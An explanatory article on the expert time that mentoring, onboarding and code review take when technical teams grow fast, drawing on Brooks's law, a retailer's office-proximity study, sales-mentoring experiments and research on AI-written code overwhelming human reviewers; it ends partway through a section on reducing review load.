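# How much expert time do mentoring, review and onboarding take when a team grows fast?

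## Why does adding people take time from those who already know the work?

When a technical team takes on new people, someone has to find them, show them how the work is done, check what they produce and answer their questions. This usually falls to the team's experts, the people who already work without supervision and can judge and teach others. A newcomer is anyone new to the team or the field who still needs an expert's help, however much experience they bring from elsewhere. A team that hires slowly may hardly notice the time this takes, but in a team that doubles within months, newcomers can outnumber experts, and teaching them takes experts' time away from the work the team grew to do.

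Will Larson, an engineering manager who joined Uber when it had almost 1,000 employees and was doubling every six months, gives an example in *Productivity in the age of hypergrowth*. A trained engineer spends about twenty of her forty hours a week training two newcomers. (Larson writes that training takes ten hours a week for each trained engineer, but he subtracts half her output, which fits ten hours for each newcomer.) Interviewing job candidates takes up to four more hours. She is also on call one week a month to respond when the live system fails, which averages five hours a week. That leaves eleven hours for her own engineering.

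Larson rates a newcomer at a third of a trained engineer's output. Two newcomers and one trained engineer therefore produce 1.16 engineers' worth of work after training time is deducted, 1.06 after interviewing is deducted as well, and slightly less than 1 after on-call duty. These numbers are assumed, and Larson calls the ratio of two newcomers to one trained engineer close to a worst case. He also admits that deducting on-call duty is unfair, since a small team has to keep its systems running too. The example is more useful for identifying the tasks that can take up engineers' time than for estimating how much time they take.

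Her mentor load, the number of newcomers she guides at once, is two. The expert-time share, the fraction of experts' working hours that newcomers take up, is 50 percent for training alone and about 60 percent when interviewing is included.

The different kinds of work that newcomers create end at different times. Interviewing depends on the rate of hiring and stops when hiring stops, even if last year's recruits are still learning the job. If, as Larson assumes, about one in ten candidates who take a phone screen eventually joins, most interviewing hours go to candidates who don't join. Onboarding is short by design. It covers the organised first weeks in which a newcomer gets access, orientation and first tasks. Mentoring is one person's continuing help to another with choosing, doing and understanding the work. It takes the most time at first and tapers off over the ramp-up time, which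 is the time from joining until a newcomer produces about as much as a trained colleague.

Estimates of how long new hires take to get up to speed vary widely. Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues (2017) write in *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* that new hires at software companies often need several weeks to match existing employees. Larson assumes six to twelve months.

Review, the checking of another person's code, experiment or draft before the team accepts it, continues after new hires are trained. At the online retailer in Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, colleagues review every change to business-critical code before it goes live, whoever wrote it. Reviewers do less teaching as new hires learn the work. One manager at the firm reported asking senior people to explain the reasoning behind the changes they suggest, which takes longer than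 pointing out the fault.

Experienced people also spend time repairing newcomers' mistakes. Steve McConnell, in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (1999), recalls new hires whose errors set back an entire project. Such repairs should become rarer as people learn, though experts make mistakes too.

### Brooks's law

The best-known statement of the problem is Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by the computer scientist Frederick Brooks: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Brooks introduced it as an outrageous oversimplification.

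The law has three parts. First, every added worker needs training in the technology, goals, strategy and plan, so the total training needed rises in proportion to the number of workers added. Second, communication grows faster than that. If each person must coordinate separately with every other person, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so going from three people to five raises the number of pairs from three to ten. Third, some tasks cannot be divided. Debugging often has to happen in sequence, and a second person cannot start a step until the first finishes the one before it.

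Brooks gives the example of a twelve man-month job (a man-month is one person's work for one month) assigned to three people for four months. They reach the first milepost after two months instead of one. If they misjudged only that first part, nine man-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the three experienced workers spends the third month training them. Brooks counts three man-months that weren't in the original estimate, one for the trainer and two for the newcomers, and concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

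Training time alone does not lead to Brooks's conclusion. Without the newcomers, three people complete six man-months of work in the time left. With them, the two experienced people who are not training complete two man-months in the third month, and all five people complete five in the fourth, for a total of seven. The enlarged team still misses the deadline, but it finishes one man-month more work than the original team would have. In Brooks's account, it loses that lead because the manager must divide among five people a job planned for three, some finished work is lost, and system testing takes longer.

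McConnell grants that training takes productive people away from their work and irritates them, but he denies that the loss is nearly large enough for Brooks's law to hold in general. He finds it absurd that three people could do enough in two months for a newcomer to need a whole month to catch up. He also argues that managers judge their own schedules badly. A project that seems three weeks from release is often six months from it, which gives new staff plenty of time to become useful.

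The disagreement is over whether newcomers produce enough before the deadline to make up for the effort of training them. Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) gives a break-even condition: a newcomer raises the team's total output by the deadline only if T > E / n. Here T is the time left after training ends, E is the effort that the team diverts into training, and n is the newcomer's output per unit of time afterwards. In Brooks's example, E is one man-month and the two newcomers together then supply two man-months a month, so they make up for their training in half a month and have a whole month to do it. The condition leaves out communication, repartitioning and any work newcomers do during training, but it shows why the date of joining matters so much.

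Few studies have tested Brooks' Law directly. In *A fourth explanation to Brooks' Law*, Gren (2019) found only one scientific article that examined it, a 1999 system-dynamics study by Hsia, Hsu and Kung in which adding people early enough put the project back on schedule. Gren argues that there is also a psychological reason for the law. A group with a new member has to settle its norms and roles again, which takes time from everyone. He bases this on research on group development and does not test it on software teams.

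Some newer evidence is consistent with Brooks's law. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), a replication of earlier work on a large set of GitHub projects, finds lower productivity in larger teams with all four of the tools it compares. This is a correlation with team size. The study doesn't isolate the effect of training or test what happens when people are added to a late project. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), dismisses the law as a description of bad management. He prefers a result from published cost models and studies that extra staff can shorten a well-estimated project by at most about 25 percent.

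Training and review take time from experts in particular, because only people who know the work can teach it and judge it. Communication takes time from everyone in a larger team, and a task that can't be divided stays slow whoever does it.

### Hours, lost output and net effect

People who disagree about how much of a burden newcomers are often measure different things. Some count the hours an expert spends on newcomers. Others count the work of her own that she doesn't finish as a result. Others measure the net effect on the team, including what the newcomers produce.

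The output lost when an expert mentors can be smaller or larger than the hours suggest. Developers surveyed for *Time Warp* (2025) reported spending only about 11 percent of a typical week coding, which is under four and a half hours in a forty-hour week. (The sample was 484 developers at Microsoft, according to *Knowledge Activation* (2026).) Five hours of mentoring could therefore take all of an expert's coding time, or may take none if they replace meetings. Shape of Code points out that even a full record of every encounter between a newcomer and the team would miss the time colleagues spend waiting for the expert's unfinished work.

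An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference. An expert produces one unit of work in an undisturbed forty-hour week. She is then given two newcomers who take twelve weeks to ramp up. During those weeks they take sixteen hours of her week, but she loses half her output because the interruptions also make some of her remaining hours less productive. Afterwards they need four hours a week, mostly for review.

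| Period | Expert's hours on newcomers | Expert's lost output | Newcomers' combined output | Net effect on the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–12, per week | 16 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Weeks 13–26, per week | 4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | +1.5 |
| All 26 weeks | 248 | 7.4 | 26.0 | +18.6 |

She has given up more than six full working weeks by the first measure and lost over a quarter of her half-year's output by the second. By the third, the team is 18.6 units better off than if she had worked alone. At week 12, however, the team was still 2.4 units behind, so the hiring would have delayed a project due that Friday, as Brooks would predict. The team made up the deficit during week 14.

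The total is positive, but three people were paid for 78 weeks in total to produce 44.6 units, so a manager short of money might dislike the same half-year that one short of time would welcome. The total also counts a unit of the newcomers' work as equal in value to a unit of the expert's, which is often false. When she helps them, the team loses the work she would otherwise have done in those hours. That loss is small if she would have spent them on routine fixes, but if only she could have settled a design that everybody else depends on, her 7.4 missing units may be worth more than all 26 of theirs.

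### Why the loss is hard to see

Few organisations record the time experienced staff spend helping newcomers. In *Time Warp*, developers reported mentoring and onboarding as among the smallest parts of their week. That average includes people with no newcomers to help, so it is a poor guide to the time spent by someone helping two. Other surveys have no obvious category for this time. *EngThrive* (2026) describes a Microsoft questionnaire on which developers divide their week among innovation, running the business and overhead (meetings, compliance and administration). Explaining old code to a newcomer could go under any of the three, and counting it as overhead makes it look like something to cut.

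Experts who spend time helping others can also look less productive when output is counted. A common measure is the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Senior engineers may submit fewer of them because they are unblocking others, mentoring and recruiting, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on the software industry. When an expert talks a newcomer through a change, it is recorded under the newcomer's name. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity*, by Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, lists mentoring and knowledge sharing among the work that teams depend on but often do not measure. It describes helping a colleague with a problem as close to impossible to count. Completed reviews are easy to count, but the total does not distinguish careful reviews from careless ones.

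Paying people for help is also difficult. The retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied expects its engineers to give feedback when asked, but it doesn't explicitly reward long comments because engineers could earn the reward with superficial remarks. Helping still took time from experienced engineers, who wrote less code when they sat near their teammates.

The benefit of that help comes later, and sometimes goes to another employer. At the retailer, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received more feedback than those whose team was split between two. By the end of the office closure that began in 2020, other employers had hired away almost a quarter of them, compared with a sixth of the engineers from split teams. These figures come from one firm, and the monthly difference behind them (1.2 percent against 0.9) only just passes the usual test of statistical significance.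 Still, the result fits an old argument by the economist Gary Becker that a firm will underinvest in skills its workers can take elsewhere. Engineers who leave take their training with them, so the firm loses it but the profession does not. The expert has spent the same hours teaching whether or not the engineer stays, and Emanuel and colleagues suspect she keeps doing it partly because she likes the people she sits with.

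## How much of their own output do experienced engineers lose?

The retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied recorded how much code each engineer wrote from 2019 to 2024, and these records can be used to estimate how much of their own output engineers lose when they help others. Because the firm never assigned mentors at random, the study relies on two events, the closing of the offices in 2020 and the return to them in 2022 and 2023. Both events changed how close engineers sat to their teammates, but they affected some engineers more than others.

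### How the study isolates the effect of sitting together

Before the pandemic, the firm's headquarters had two buildings, a ten-minute walk apart. Some teams sat together in one building, and others had members in both. These split teams tended to meet online, because their daily meetings lasted only ten or fifteen minutes and weren't worth the walk. When the offices closed, engineers whose whole team had sat together lost a good deal of contact with their teammates, more than engineers on split teams did.

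Difference-in-differences uses an uneven change like this one by subtracting the change in one group from the change in the other over the same months, so that anything that affected both groups equally, such as the general disruption of the pandemic, drops out. With the offices open, engineers whose teams sat together received 1.92 more review comments per program (one distinct change to the shared code) than engineers on split teams. After the closure they received only 0.57 more. The study's estimate of the effect of losing proximity is the difference, 1.35 comments per program. Comparing each engineer with her own earlier record raises the estimate to 1.47, which is 18.3 percent of the 8.04 comments per program that engineers had been receiving when their teams sat together.

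The data from around the closure cover 1,055 engineers on 304 teams from August 2019 to December 2020. These engineers wrote 29,809 programs and received 174,014 review comments.

The method is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths had the offices stayed open. That may not hold, because nine in ten engineers on split teams built internal tools, compared with fewer than four in ten on teams that sat together. The study therefore compares engineers who do the same kind of work and are similar in age and time at the firm. Feedback in the two groups also moved in parallel before the closure. The most convincing evidence is that the closure changed comments from colleagues outside the team by about the same amount in both groups. If teams that had sat together had started writing code that needed less discussion, those outside reviewers should have commented less on it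 too.

The study uses a different comparison for the return to the office, because the firm had by then moved its headquarters into one building. It compares teams based entirely there with teams that had members in other cities or working permanently from home. In the first return, the firm asked engineers to come in two days a week, and they averaged 0.6. In the second, it asked for three days, and they averaged 1.9. On a typical weekday in the second return, an engineer on a headquarters team had 27 percent of her teammates nearby, compared with 13 percent for an engineer on a scattered team, a much smaller difference than before the pandemic. The records for these years cover all the firm's code and show which programs failed, but they don't include review comments.

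### What newcomers gained

Newcomers got most of the extra feedback. When the offices closed, engineers with less than sixteen months at the firm lost 2.03 comments per program relative to similar engineers on split teams, and longer-serving engineers lost 1.13. Helpful comments fell by 23 percent, more than comments in general. To measure helpfulness, Emanuel and colleagues paid outside engineers to rate 5,377 comments and used the ratings to train a model that scored the rest. Women lost far more feedback than men (3.71 comments per program against 1.01), partly because they asked fewer colleagues for help when they couldn't ask in person.

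Code quality also improved. In the second return, engineers on headquarters teams were 1.4 percentage points less likely to write a program that the firm had to reverse immediately, which happened to about 3.5 percent of programs. They were also 2.2 points less likely to add files that somebody deleted within six months. Engineers new to the firm improved roughly twice as much as average on both measures, though the estimate for deleted files is too imprecise to rule out chance.

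A nearby reviewer can improve a program without its writer learning anything. The period when everybody worked from home is a better test of learning, because engineers who had sat with their teams before the offices closed and those who hadn't were by then getting similar amounts of feedback. Those who had sat with their teams were still 3.1 percentage points less likely to write a program that the firm reversed, and 2.4 points less likely to add files that were soon deleted. When Emanuel and colleagues compare engineers who were by then on the same team, in the appendix, the first gap shrinks to 1.8 points, which could be due to chance, but the second grows slightly.

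### What experienced engineers lost

Engineers count as senior in the study after sixteen months at the firm. Before the offices closed, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code-base than senior engineers on split teams. After the closure the difference disappeared, and the senior engineers who had sat with their teams gained 0.58 programs a month relative to those on split teams. While the offices were open, newer engineers wrote about the same amount on both kinds of team.

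The study doesn't report an average for senior engineers alone, so these figures can't be reliably converted into percentages. The nearest figure is 1.71 programs a month, the average for all engineers, new and senior, whose teams sat together. Adding back the lost 0.76 gives 2.47 programs, and the loss is 31 percent of that. Dividing 0.76 by 1.71 gives 44 percent, but this measures the loss against output that it had already reduced. Both percentages are unreliable because senior engineers may have written more or less than the average.

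| Estimate, in programs a month | Engineers | Comparison | Average for the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 fewer | 16 months or more at the firm | Teams that sat together against split teams, before the closure | Not given |
| 0.58 relative gain | 16 months or more at the firm | Change after the closure | Not given |
| 0.30 relative gain | Under 16 months at the firm | Change after the closure | Not given |
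| 0.39 relative gain | All | Change after the closure | 1.71 (gain of 23%) |
| 0.91 fewer | All | Headquarters teams against scattered teams, second return | 7.83 (11.7% fewer) |
| 1.4 fewer | Aged 29 or over | Headquarters teams against scattered teams, second return | Not given |

The first four rows count only programs in the main code-base, and the last two count programs in all the firm's code. The study's main text reports a gain for all engineers of 0.48 rather than 0.39, but 0.48 matches the appendix estimates that don't compare each engineer with her own earlier record.

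The main codebase may have been a small part of the work. In the later records, it accounts for fewer than one program in ten, judging by the percentages in the appendix. The share may have been higher in 2019, when the sample was different, but an engineer who moved to other code would still have looked like one who had stopped writing code. Senior engineers probably lost a smaller share of their total output than either percentage above.

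The second return provides some confirmation. Engineers aged 29 or over on headquarters teams wrote 1.4 fewer programs a month than engineers of similar age on scattered teams, while younger engineers showed no detectable difference. But age is a different measure of experience from time at the firm. A 35-year-old in her first week is experienced by age but a newcomer by time at the firm. The 11.7 percent figure covers engineers of every age, so it isn't specific to experienced engineers.

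Both gaps also look smaller when the study measures them against the period when the offices were shut. Even then, older engineers on headquarters teams were writing about 0.4 fewer programs a month, so the gap that opened with the second return is closer to 1.0 than to 1.4. For all engineers it is 0.6, or about 8 percent, and for those with sixteen months or more at the firm it is also 0.6. Either result could be due to chance, as could the declines in lines of code and files changed.

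Experienced engineers wrote less code near their teammates on both occasions, so we can be fairly confident about the direction of the effect, but not its size. The closure gives the more precise estimates, but only for part of the firm's code.

### How much of the loss comes from mentoring?

The study varied where people sat, and sitting together changes more than mentoring. The written comments alone seem too few to explain the loss. A team that sat together had six to seven people and wrote about eleven or twelve programs a month. An extra 1.47 comments per program is about seventeen comments a month for the team, or about 270 words at the average length of sixteen words. Reviewers on split teams also had to read the code, so the extra work is mostly thinking and typing. If three senior colleagues shared it, each would write about six short comments a month, which can hardly explain a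 loss of three-quarters of a program each.

The rest of the loss probably came from things the records don't show. People who sit together can ask each other questions in person, so Emanuel and colleagues argue that online feedback understates how much they help each other. When they presented their findings at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut." She had felt more productive at home and had worried that it was because she was mentoring less.

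But teammates also chat and interrupt each other for reasons unrelated to teaching, and counting that as mentoring would overstate how much output engineers lose to it. Engineers on split teams worked in open-plan offices too, so the comparison removes the effect of general noise but not of distraction by one's own team. Newer engineers who had sat with their teams gained 0.30 programs a month after the closure. Emanuel and colleagues think this was because earlier feedback had made them more skilled, but it could also be because their teammates had stopped interrupting them. If fewer interruptions also account for 0.30 of the senior engineers' 0.58, only about half of the senior engineers' gain came from mentoring less. The standard errors on the two estimates are wide enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

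The gap between the two groups also understates how much output experienced engineers lose by helping colleagues, because the study compares more help with less help, not with none. Engineers on split teams still received about six comments on each program, and their senior colleagues still answered questions.

The study counts engineers as senior once they have been at the firm for more than sixteen months, so many of its senior engineers were still fairly new. Before the closure, half of the 1,055 engineers had been at the firm for eleven months or less, and nine in ten for three and a half years or less. Someone with sixteen months at the firm may work without supervision but still not be the person colleagues go to with their hardest problems. If those problems go to a few people with much longer experience, the average for all senior engineers understates how much output those few lose.

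The short tenures also make the firm more relevant to fast growth. Quits were relatively rare before the pandemic, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Power of Proximity* (2024), the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study. If few people were leaving and half had arrived within the past eleven months, the firm must have been hiring quickly. However, the study did not vary the number of newcomers per senior engineer, and a team with a higher ratio would presumably lose more output.

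Counting programs could exaggerate a senior engineer's loss if she writes fewer but bigger ones. The appendix largely rules this out, since senior engineers who were separated from their teammates also gained 134 lines of code and 3.5 changed files a month relative to the others. Better code does not seem to make up for the shortfall in the second return either, since older and longer-serving engineers on both kinds of team were about equally likely to add files that somebody later deleted. The true loss is larger if mentoring also displaces design and planning, which the counts miss, or if senior engineers write the programs that others are waiting for.

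### Output now or skill later

Liberty Street Economics describes the result as a trade-off between current and future output. Experienced people produce more when they work at home, but time together trains the people who will do the work later.

Senior and newer engineers were about equal in number, so by the study's estimates the firm lost 0.76 programs per newer engineer for each month they spent together. If the gain of 0.30 programs came entirely from better skills, the firm got back that many per newer engineer in each later month. At that rate, it would take roughly two and a half months of later work to make up for one month of teaching, and two and a half years to make up for a year of it. Many of these engineers had left for other employers by the end of the closure, so counting programs alone, the firm could easily have lost more than it gained.

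The argument for teaching therefore depends a good deal on quality. An engineer who writes 7.8 programs a month with a serious-mistake rate 3.1 percentage points lower causes about one fewer emergency reversal every four months. The value of that depends on the cost of a failure, which the study does not estimate. For an online shop, the cost might be lost sales during an outage.

A firm can also avoid some of this loss of output by hiring people who need less teaching. During the closure, less than a third of the retailer's new engineers were under 29, compared with more than half before the closure and after the return. Other causes may have contributed, since the closure also changed who was willing to apply. Experienced recruits would still need to learn the firm's own code and tools.

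Where newcomers sit also affects everyone else's learning. Before the pandemic, teams that had no free desk nearby sometimes put a new hire in the other building. This split sixteen teams that had previously sat together. Their original members still sat side by side, but they exchanged about 1.7 fewer comments per program than those in teams with room for the newcomer. The estimate is large but imprecise. The drop probably occurred because the whole team moved its meetings online for one person. Feedback among existing members did not fall in this way when the newcomer had a desk nearby. A team that outgrows its room may therefore lose some of the teaching its members already gave each other.

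### Mentors in a sales centre

Engineers at the retailer helped whoever asked, but companies can also organise mentoring as a programme with fixed meetings. *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?*, by Jason Sandvik, Richard Saouma and colleagues, tested such a programme with new telephone sales agents at a large American firm in 2019. After two weeks of training, some recruits got a mentor, who was an experienced agent rather than a supervisor. Each pair was supposed to meet for thirty minutes a week for four weeks.

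The firm randomly assigned 52 groups of recruits to two versions of the programme. In the compulsory version, it gave about half the recruits a mentor without asking whether they wanted one. Those with a mentor earned 18.6 percent more revenue a day over their first two months than those without, and about 45 percent of that effect remained in months three to six. In the voluntary version, the firm asked recruits whether they wanted a mentor and drew lots to decide which of those who said yes would get one. Mentoring had no measurable effect on these volunteers.

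Part of the reason is that the recruits who most needed help often turned it down. Those who declined a mentor sold about 31 percent less than those who volunteered for one but didn't get one. When mentoring was compulsory, it raised revenue by about 38 percent among the recruits most likely to have declined it. A team that offers experts' time only to people who ask for it may be helping those who would have managed anyway.

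These estimates cover only the recruits' sales. Daily revenue accounts for the time a recruit spends in meetings, but not the time the mentor spends. The mentor's loss could hardly have mattered, though. A half-hour meeting takes 1.25 percent of her forty-hour week. New agents sold about 30 percent less than experienced ones, so a gain of 18.6 percent in a recruit's sales equals about 13 percent of a veteran's. That is about ten times the mentor's loss, even if she sold nothing during the meeting and would otherwise have been selling at her usual rate. Many meetings also didn't happen. Pairs in the compulsory version recorded 2.3 on average, or about seventy minutes for each recruit over the whole programme.

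An experiment by the same researchers is better evidence that helping need not reduce output. In *The Power (of) Lunch and the Role of Incentives*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2018) encouraged agents at a sales firm to discuss how they sold with a randomly chosen partner, in short meetings and over lunch. Average revenue rose during the experiment and stayed higher afterwards. Paying partners for each other's improvement produced smaller and less lasting gains. Both partners were working agents, so the average includes the sales of those who gave advice. The best agents could still have sold less if the weaker ones' gains outweighed the loss.

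The main difference between the sales agents and the engineers is the amount of help. The sales agents' seventy minutes over a month is very little compared with the steady contact among engineers who share a room. The sales firm also scheduled the meetings, so mentors knew when they would have to stop work, whereas an engineer at the next desk can be interrupted at any time. The firm paid mentors about $10 in internal currency for each confirmed meeting and told them that mentoring would help their chances of promotion. The retailer's engineers had no comparable reward for long or careful feedback.

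Sales work is also easier to interrupt than programming. One agent handles each call from start to finish, and the firm's software sends incoming calls to the next available agent. While a mentor is in a meeting, a colleague can usually answer the call she would have taken, so the firm may lose nothing even if she loses the commission. Nobody automatically takes over an engineer's half-finished program, and she may need time to find her place again after an interruption.

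There was also less to teach, since experienced agents were only about 30 percent more productive than new ones. It didn't take long to become experienced enough to help. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues report in *Internet Appendix to “Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?”* that the mentors were about 23 years old on average and had been at the firm for between 1.1 and 1.4 years. They also checked whether the programme merely replaced informal help agents were already giving, and found no sign that it did.

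Even so, the firm left 217 recruits out of the programme, more than a quarter of those it hired during the experiment, largely because it had too few mentors. The shortages usually happened when one group of recruits arrived soon after another had finished training. At other times the firm expected so many calls that it could not spare experienced agents for half an hour a week.

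## How much expert time goes into reviewing other people's work?

A software team can't skip review as easily as the sales firm skipped mentoring when it was busy, because a change normally needs somebody's approval before it enters the shared code. Review also covers everyone's work, so experts already spend time on it before any newcomer arrives. Newcomers add more changes to review, and their changes usually need closer reading.

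### What happens in one review

Suppose a newcomer at an online shop has to fix a bug that sometimes shows customers the wrong discount. She changes forty lines and opens a pull request. Automatic checks build the program, run the existing tests and flag badly formatted lines without supervision. She then picks a reviewer, or a tool suggests one.

The reviewer first works out whether the change solves the right problem. Suppose a programmer adds forty lines of arithmetic to correct a wrong discount in a shop's software. If the real cause is an out-of-date price list, the new code hides the fault instead of fixing it, and only someone who knows where the shop gets its prices would suspect this. Checking the lines themselves takes less knowledge. Any competent programmer can spot a confusing name, a missing test or a calculation that fails on an empty basket. But working out what else the change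 affects requires an expert. If the refunds program uses the same number, customers may now get back more than they paid, and a reviewer couldn't discover this by reading only the forty lines.

An expert reviewer comments on lines of the change, the newcomer revises the code, and the reviewer reads it again. This may repeat several times, and each time the reviewer has to remember what the change was for. To approve it, she has to know the system well enough to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

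In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a developer at a large software company described an AI-written fix that looked right on its own and solved the reported problem, but would have damaged the way users view their mail almost all of the time. The team noticed only after it had accepted the change.

### Hours a week

The most objective measurement comes from the logs of Google's code review tool. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues used five weeks of these logs to estimate how long developers spent reviewing, counting a run of actions as one session until ten minutes passed without activity. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on review, with a median of 2.6. In an earlier survey by Bosu and Carver, *Impact of Peer Code Review on Peer Impression Formation* (2013), open-source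 developers reported spending 6.4 hours a week, twice the Google average.

The newest figure is higher still. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at the large software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week, which is 15 to 25 percent of a forty-hour week and more than the roughly four and a half hours that developers in *Time Warp* spent coding.

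The studies cover different people and measure time differently, so their figures don't show that review has tripled since 2018. The Google logs count only time in the tool, which leaves out time a reviewer spends trying out the change on her own machine or asking its author a question in person. Survey answers can include such work, but they depend on memory. The open-source figure was also already high long before AI tools could write code. Newman and colleagues invited only people who had commented on code in the previous six weeks, which leaves out developers who rarely review. About 9 percent of those invited answered, and people who were fed up with reviewing may have been more eager to do so.

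None of these figures separates newcomers' code from everyone else's, so a typical reviewer at the company must spend less than 15 to 25 percent of their time reviewing newcomers' code. The share could be larger for an expert whose colleagues are mostly newcomers. Review seems to take time from other work for some people, since 28 percent of respondents said it affected their other responsibilities at least half the time.

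### A few people do much of the reviewing

People also share the work unevenly, which an average doesn't show. One example is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which volunteers and company engineers develop together by email. Developers send proposed changes, called patches, to a mailing list where anyone can comment, and the maintainers responsible for each part of the kernel decide what to accept. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied the memory management list, where traffic grew from 17,108 emails in 2015 to 49,855 in 2025.

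The study's sample from 2024 contains 228 discussions, with 1,633 patches and 3,950 replies. More than half of the patches (53.2 percent) got no review. Maintainers sent 36.4 percent of all replies. One maintainer sent 13.7 percent, but it is unclear from the study whether this is a share of all replies or only of the maintainers' replies. That maintainer sent about 540 emails in the first case and about 200 in the second.

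Only 21.5 percent of patches needed something that maintainers alone can do, such as merging the patch into the main code. Other developers may review the rest, but Lin and colleagues suggest that most of them don't feel confident judging complex patches outside the parts of the code they know.

Research on who wrote the kernel makes that explanation plausible. *Assessing Code Authorship* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2017) found that the top 3 percent of authors were responsible for hundreds of files each, while three-quarters were responsible for at most 11. Most authors (62 percent) were specialists. The study doesn't cover reviewing, but someone who knows 11 files will struggle to check a change that affects a hundred others.

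Most of the replies are the kind that require an expert. Lin and colleagues read twenty random replies from each year since 2015. Design was the main subject of 40 percent, style of 12 percent and security of 8 percent. Automatic tools produced only 7 percent, and the rest were messages such as casual remarks or copying in someone who had been left out. In one reply about design, a reviewer explained that a particular instruction for keeping memory operations in order works only after certain kinds of operation, a detail that a programmer could write good code for years without needing to know.

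The share of unreviewed patches is less certain than the concentration. In a separate sample going back to 2015, 74 percent of patches had no review, so the share depends a lot on which discussions are sampled. Developers also send patches in series, and someone who replies to one message may have read the others.

Companies can assign reviewers, so they may spread the work more evenly than volunteers do. Even so, the busiest reviewers at the company that Newman and colleagues studied seem to have a harder time than average. Most of the 24 interviewees were among the people who had commented on the most pull requests. They complained of authors who repeated mistakes or ignored their comments. Randomly sampled survey respondents, by contrast, tended to say that both problems had become less common since AI tools arrived. Some of the interviewees worked on old code, which AI tools handle badly,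 so a heavy load may not be the only reason for the difference.

### What AI-written code has done to review

AI tools have made code much faster to write, but someone still has to check it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of how this affects experts. It examined GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code to programmers, which came out as a limited preview in June 2021 and officially supported only five programming languages. The study followed 1,699 contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects for a year before the preview and a year after. Like the study of the retailer, it used difference-in-differences, comparing people who worked in supported languages such as Python with people who worked in others such as Java.

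In the study, core developers are the quarter of contributors who made the most commits (recorded changes to the code) before the preview. Afterwards, core developers in the supported languages reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests relative to the comparison group, and their own commits fell by 19 percent. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5 percent more commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI helped less experienced people submit more code, and that experts wrote less code themselves because they had to check those submissions.

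The extra reviewing seems too small to explain the lost commits. Core developers had been reviewing about 166 pull requests a year, so a 6.5 percent rise is about eleven more, or less than one a month. They had been making 976 commits a year, so a 19 percent drop is about 185 fewer. Each extra review would have had to displace about seventeen commits. The rise in reviews could also be due to chance (p = 0.086). There is clearer evidence that core developers reviewed code in more projects, about 5 percent more, which suggests that their attention was more divided.

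The fall in commits is hard to interpret too. Core developers did not submit detectably fewer pull requests, so they may have been putting the same work into fewer commits. People chosen because they had an unusually busy year also tend to be less busy the next, with or without Copilot. The study's equations have no separate term for how the busiest developers in the other languages changed, so this tendency may account for some of the 19 percent. Xu and colleagues also could see which language people worked in, but not whether they used Copilot.

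*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm with much newer tools. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and the firm put no limit on spending on AI tools. It reached the target in the tenth month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

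| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The firm's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

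The percentages in the table understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so fast. The number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. It seems that each reviewer had limited time for careful review, and that the firm got more careful review mainly by adding reviewers. However, the study counts reviews, not hours, and someone who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. It also reports the load for all reviewers together, so the firm's few most knowledgeable people could have had a much larger increase.

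He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have caught little, in which case experts could safely have done less of it, or the faults may take longer to show. The study can't rule out either explanation, because its measures miss defects that nobody reverses and code that becomes harder to maintain. With fewer comments, reviewers also teach less. At the surveyed company, 62 percent of respondents agreed that reviewing felt less like mentoring than it had before AI-assisted coding, and 19 percent disagreed.

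Among reviewers there, 56 percent said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder than it was before AI, and 22 percent said it had become easier. Pull requests were larger, and authors were more often unable to explain what they had submitted.

The last problem may matter most for a growing team. Reviewers usually decide how closely to read a change partly by what they know of its author, so a newcomer who proves reliable needs less of their time over time. When reviewers can't tell how much of a change its author wrote or understood, knowing the author helps them little. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that every change now needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code." If that is common, training a newcomer saves reviewers less time than it used to.

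### Ways to reduce the load

One response is to have AI review the code as well, which many developers already do. In the survey, 82 percent had used AI for review, and most of those used it at least half the time. Seventy-eight percent said it had improved the quality of their reviewing, and 68 percent said it had made them faster.

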